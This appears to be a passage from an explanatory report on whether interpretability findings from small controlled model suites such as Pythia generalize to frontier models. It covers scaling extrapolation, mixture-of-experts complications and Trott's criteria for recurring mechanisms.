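| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13 |

Training Pythia-12B, the largest model in the suite, took about 840 times (2.9 powers of ten) as much compute as training Pythia-14M, the smallest. Grok 4 used 4.4 powers of ten more compute than Pythia-12B, a gap about 1.5 times the span of the whole suite on a log scale.

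The Grok 4 figure is uncertain because Epoch AI based it on public statements by xAI, which Epoch describes as often vague. The figure may also no longer represent the frontier. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate the largest run would now be near 4 × 10²⁷, though Epoch names no such model.

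Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on Epoch's capability index, with 174 points.

### What no controlled suite contains

Frontier models also differ from the suites in kind.

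Qwen3 and Gemma 4 include mixture-of-experts models, but no controlled suite has them at several sizes. Patching is hard to interpret in these models, and not only because the two original prompts may be routed to different experts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that changes which experts later layers select, so the researcher can't tell the effect of the patched information from the effect of the new routing. One remedy would be to hold the routing fixed during the patched run. The search space for circuits is also larger, because a layer that sends each token to 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations.

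Pythia's training included no reinforcement learning. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI said it spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggests how much training without reinforcement learning can leave out. On OpenAI's measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training, except that GPT-4.5 was larger. The measurement has weaknesses, including a small set of test text and a possible change of tokenizer that was not corrected for.

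Ai2 trained the Olmo 3 Instruct models to call functions at both 7B and 32B, so researchers can compare tool use at two sizes. They can't make this comparison with Pythia.

**Hard tasks.** A size comparison can't include models that fail the task, such as Pythia-1.4B on Gao and Gao's labelling task.

### Predicting the largest model from the smaller ones

Researchers can test whether a trend extends to larger models without leaving the suite:

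1. Measure the same quantity at every size, such as the effect of removing a circuit.
2. Set the largest model aside and choose the form of the curve from the others.
3. Fit the curve, predict the value for the largest model, and write down an interval.
4. Compare the prediction with the measurement.

A small version of this test is possible with Gao and Gao's figures for Qwen3. The predictions below come from a straight line fitted to the three smaller models' figures against the logarithm of model size.

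| Effect (nats) | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Predicted, 8B | Measured, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for the right label, fitting words | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.3 | 6.74 |
| Removing all readers, summed | −2.1 | −2.6 | −4.7 | −5.3 | −5.9 |
| Removing all brakes, summed | +0.8 | +1.2 | +3.8 | +4.4 | +3.3 |
| Switching on the gate | +1.75 | +0.95 | +0.25 | −0.3 | +1.11 |

The line predicts the model's behaviour and the readers' effect to within about 10 per cent, but it overestimates the brakes by a third and gives the gate the wrong sign. Behaviour can therefore follow a smooth trend even when parts of the mechanism do not. The matching heads in the 4B and 8B models also suggest that the two began from related weights, which would make the test easier than it should be.

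With so few sizes, even an accurate prediction is weak evidence. A line fitted to three points leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter, and the usual 95 per cent interval for the margin at 8B runs from about −5 to 17 nats, which excludes almost nothing. A series of three sizes is worse, because the line passes exactly through the two smaller ones and leaves no scatter to measure. The standard formula multiplies the estimated error by 12.7 with three fitted points, 4.3 with four and 2.6 with seven. A suite of eight sizes can therefore support a quantitative prediction slightly beyond its range, while a suite of three or four can mostly show only the direction of a trend.

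The intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation based on Pythia-like data, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that ordinary 95 per cent intervals held at every larger, held-out scale only 61 per cent of the time. Requiring them all to hold at once explains part of the shortfall, but the paper also attributes it to assumptions that fail when the curve is extended beyond the fitted range. Predictions at larger scales depend most on the largest model in the fit. The interactive page *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets a reader remove the larger runs from a fit that predicts results at 10²¹ and 10²² operations. The predictions get worse when the largest of the small runs is removed, and the fit collapses as more are removed.

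Success on the held-out model shows only that the trend continues under the recipe all the sizes share. A different recipe can change results greatly. Ai2's OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3 32B have about the same number of parameters and used about the same pretraining compute, near 10²⁴ operations. But on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the OLMo 2 assistant scored 0.9 per cent and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1 per cent. A curve fitted to size or pretraining compute would have predicted almost no difference.

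Abilities may also appear abruptly while the underlying measure moves smoothly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company's models began producing "groundbreaking results" on open mathematics problems once the text-prediction measure reached about 0.76. Someone who had correctly forecast that number would still not have known what the model could do. thezvi also doubts that better text prediction caused the jump.

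### Which claims travel best

Trott defines a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data, so a finding about one model is like a finding about one person in a study. To extend it, a researcher has to say which population the model represents, and few do. With Trott's five senses of "the same mechanism" (function, timing, position, connections and region of weight space), researchers can specify which part of a finding should carry over.

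He tested timing and position on heads that attend to the previous token. He fed sentences from ten English stories to nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, at 16 checkpoints. For head *h* and a sentence of *n* tokens, the score is

*R*ₕ = (1 / (*n* − 1)) Σᵢ *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1), for *i* = 2 to *n*

where *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of attention that token *i* gives to the token before it. A score of 0.6 means that, on average, the head puts 60 per cent of its attention there.

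The strongest head's score rose near step 1,000 at every size, and a single curve fitted all 36 models with an R² of 0.95. The curves of models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores, but the layer containing the strongest head varied between seeds and even more between sizes.

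This is good evidence that timing is more consistent than position in Pythia. But the checkpoints near the rise are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so its timing is known only roughly. The curves' common shape also accounts for some of the correlation, as it did for the probes in PolyPythias. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

Combined with the other studies, his criteria suggest a rough order.

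- **Function** travels best. Induction heads appear in both Anthropic's and EleutherAI's models, and Gao and Gao's readers appear in three families. This is partly because the claim asks so little: any head that passes the test counts, wherever it is and however it got there.
- **Connections** have support from fewer studies. The link between an induction head and the earlier head that feeds it is nearly part of the definition. For indirect objects, Tigges and colleagues found the same sequence of steps at several Pythia sizes.
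- **Timing** carries over within a suite, to within a factor of a few in tokens. Between recipes it shifts with batch size and context length. In most commercial families, outsiders can't check it at all.
- **Position** travels worst. Relative depth can tell a researcher where to start looking, but a head number or an exact layer from another model is no guide.
- **Region of weight space** is the least tested across sizes. The closest evidence is Lan and colleagues' comparison of how dictionary latents are arranged in two sizes of Gemma 2.

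Trott also suggests that mechanisms are likely to recur if they work on the units the model itself handles, such as repeated tokens, and directly help predict the next token. Some of these mechanisms can also extend to more abstract patterns. Induction heads have all these properties, so it is reasonable to expect them in a frontier model. Pythia does not provide similar grounds for predicting the heads responsible for refusals.

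### Small suites or the strongest open models

Researchers can change one cause and hold the rest fixed only in small suites. He et al. retrained a 31-million-parameter model four times to show that the readout's learning rate affects when mechanisms form. Nobody outside a large company can do that at 400 billion parameters, and researchers can't tell from a single finished model why a mechanism formed.

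The opposing view is that frontier models differ too much for such findings to be worth much. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that because the models differ in training data and architecture, each needs a separate analysis, not a search for universal mechanisms. In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that if mechanisms mostly don't recur, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

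If a tool could automatically map any new model, researchers might have little need to extrapolate from old ones. Trott replies that they would still need a theory to describe how the maps differ. Current tools are also far from being able to map any new model. Barez and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours to train, and they describe circuit discovery as potentially impractical at frontier scale.

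The evidence that models share functions is strong enough that studying each model from scratch would waste effort, but too narrow to justify treating Pythia as a stand-in for a frontier model. Researchers can use a suite to test whether batch size changes when induction heads form. To find out whether a deployed model's refusals depend on a few heads, they need to study that model, because results from a different model can only suggest where to look.

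Researchers may have to study the most consequential abilities in models outside the suites. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. No Pythia model could attempt the task. Researchers can look for the mechanism in GLM's weights, but they would need checkpoints from its developer to learn when it formed.
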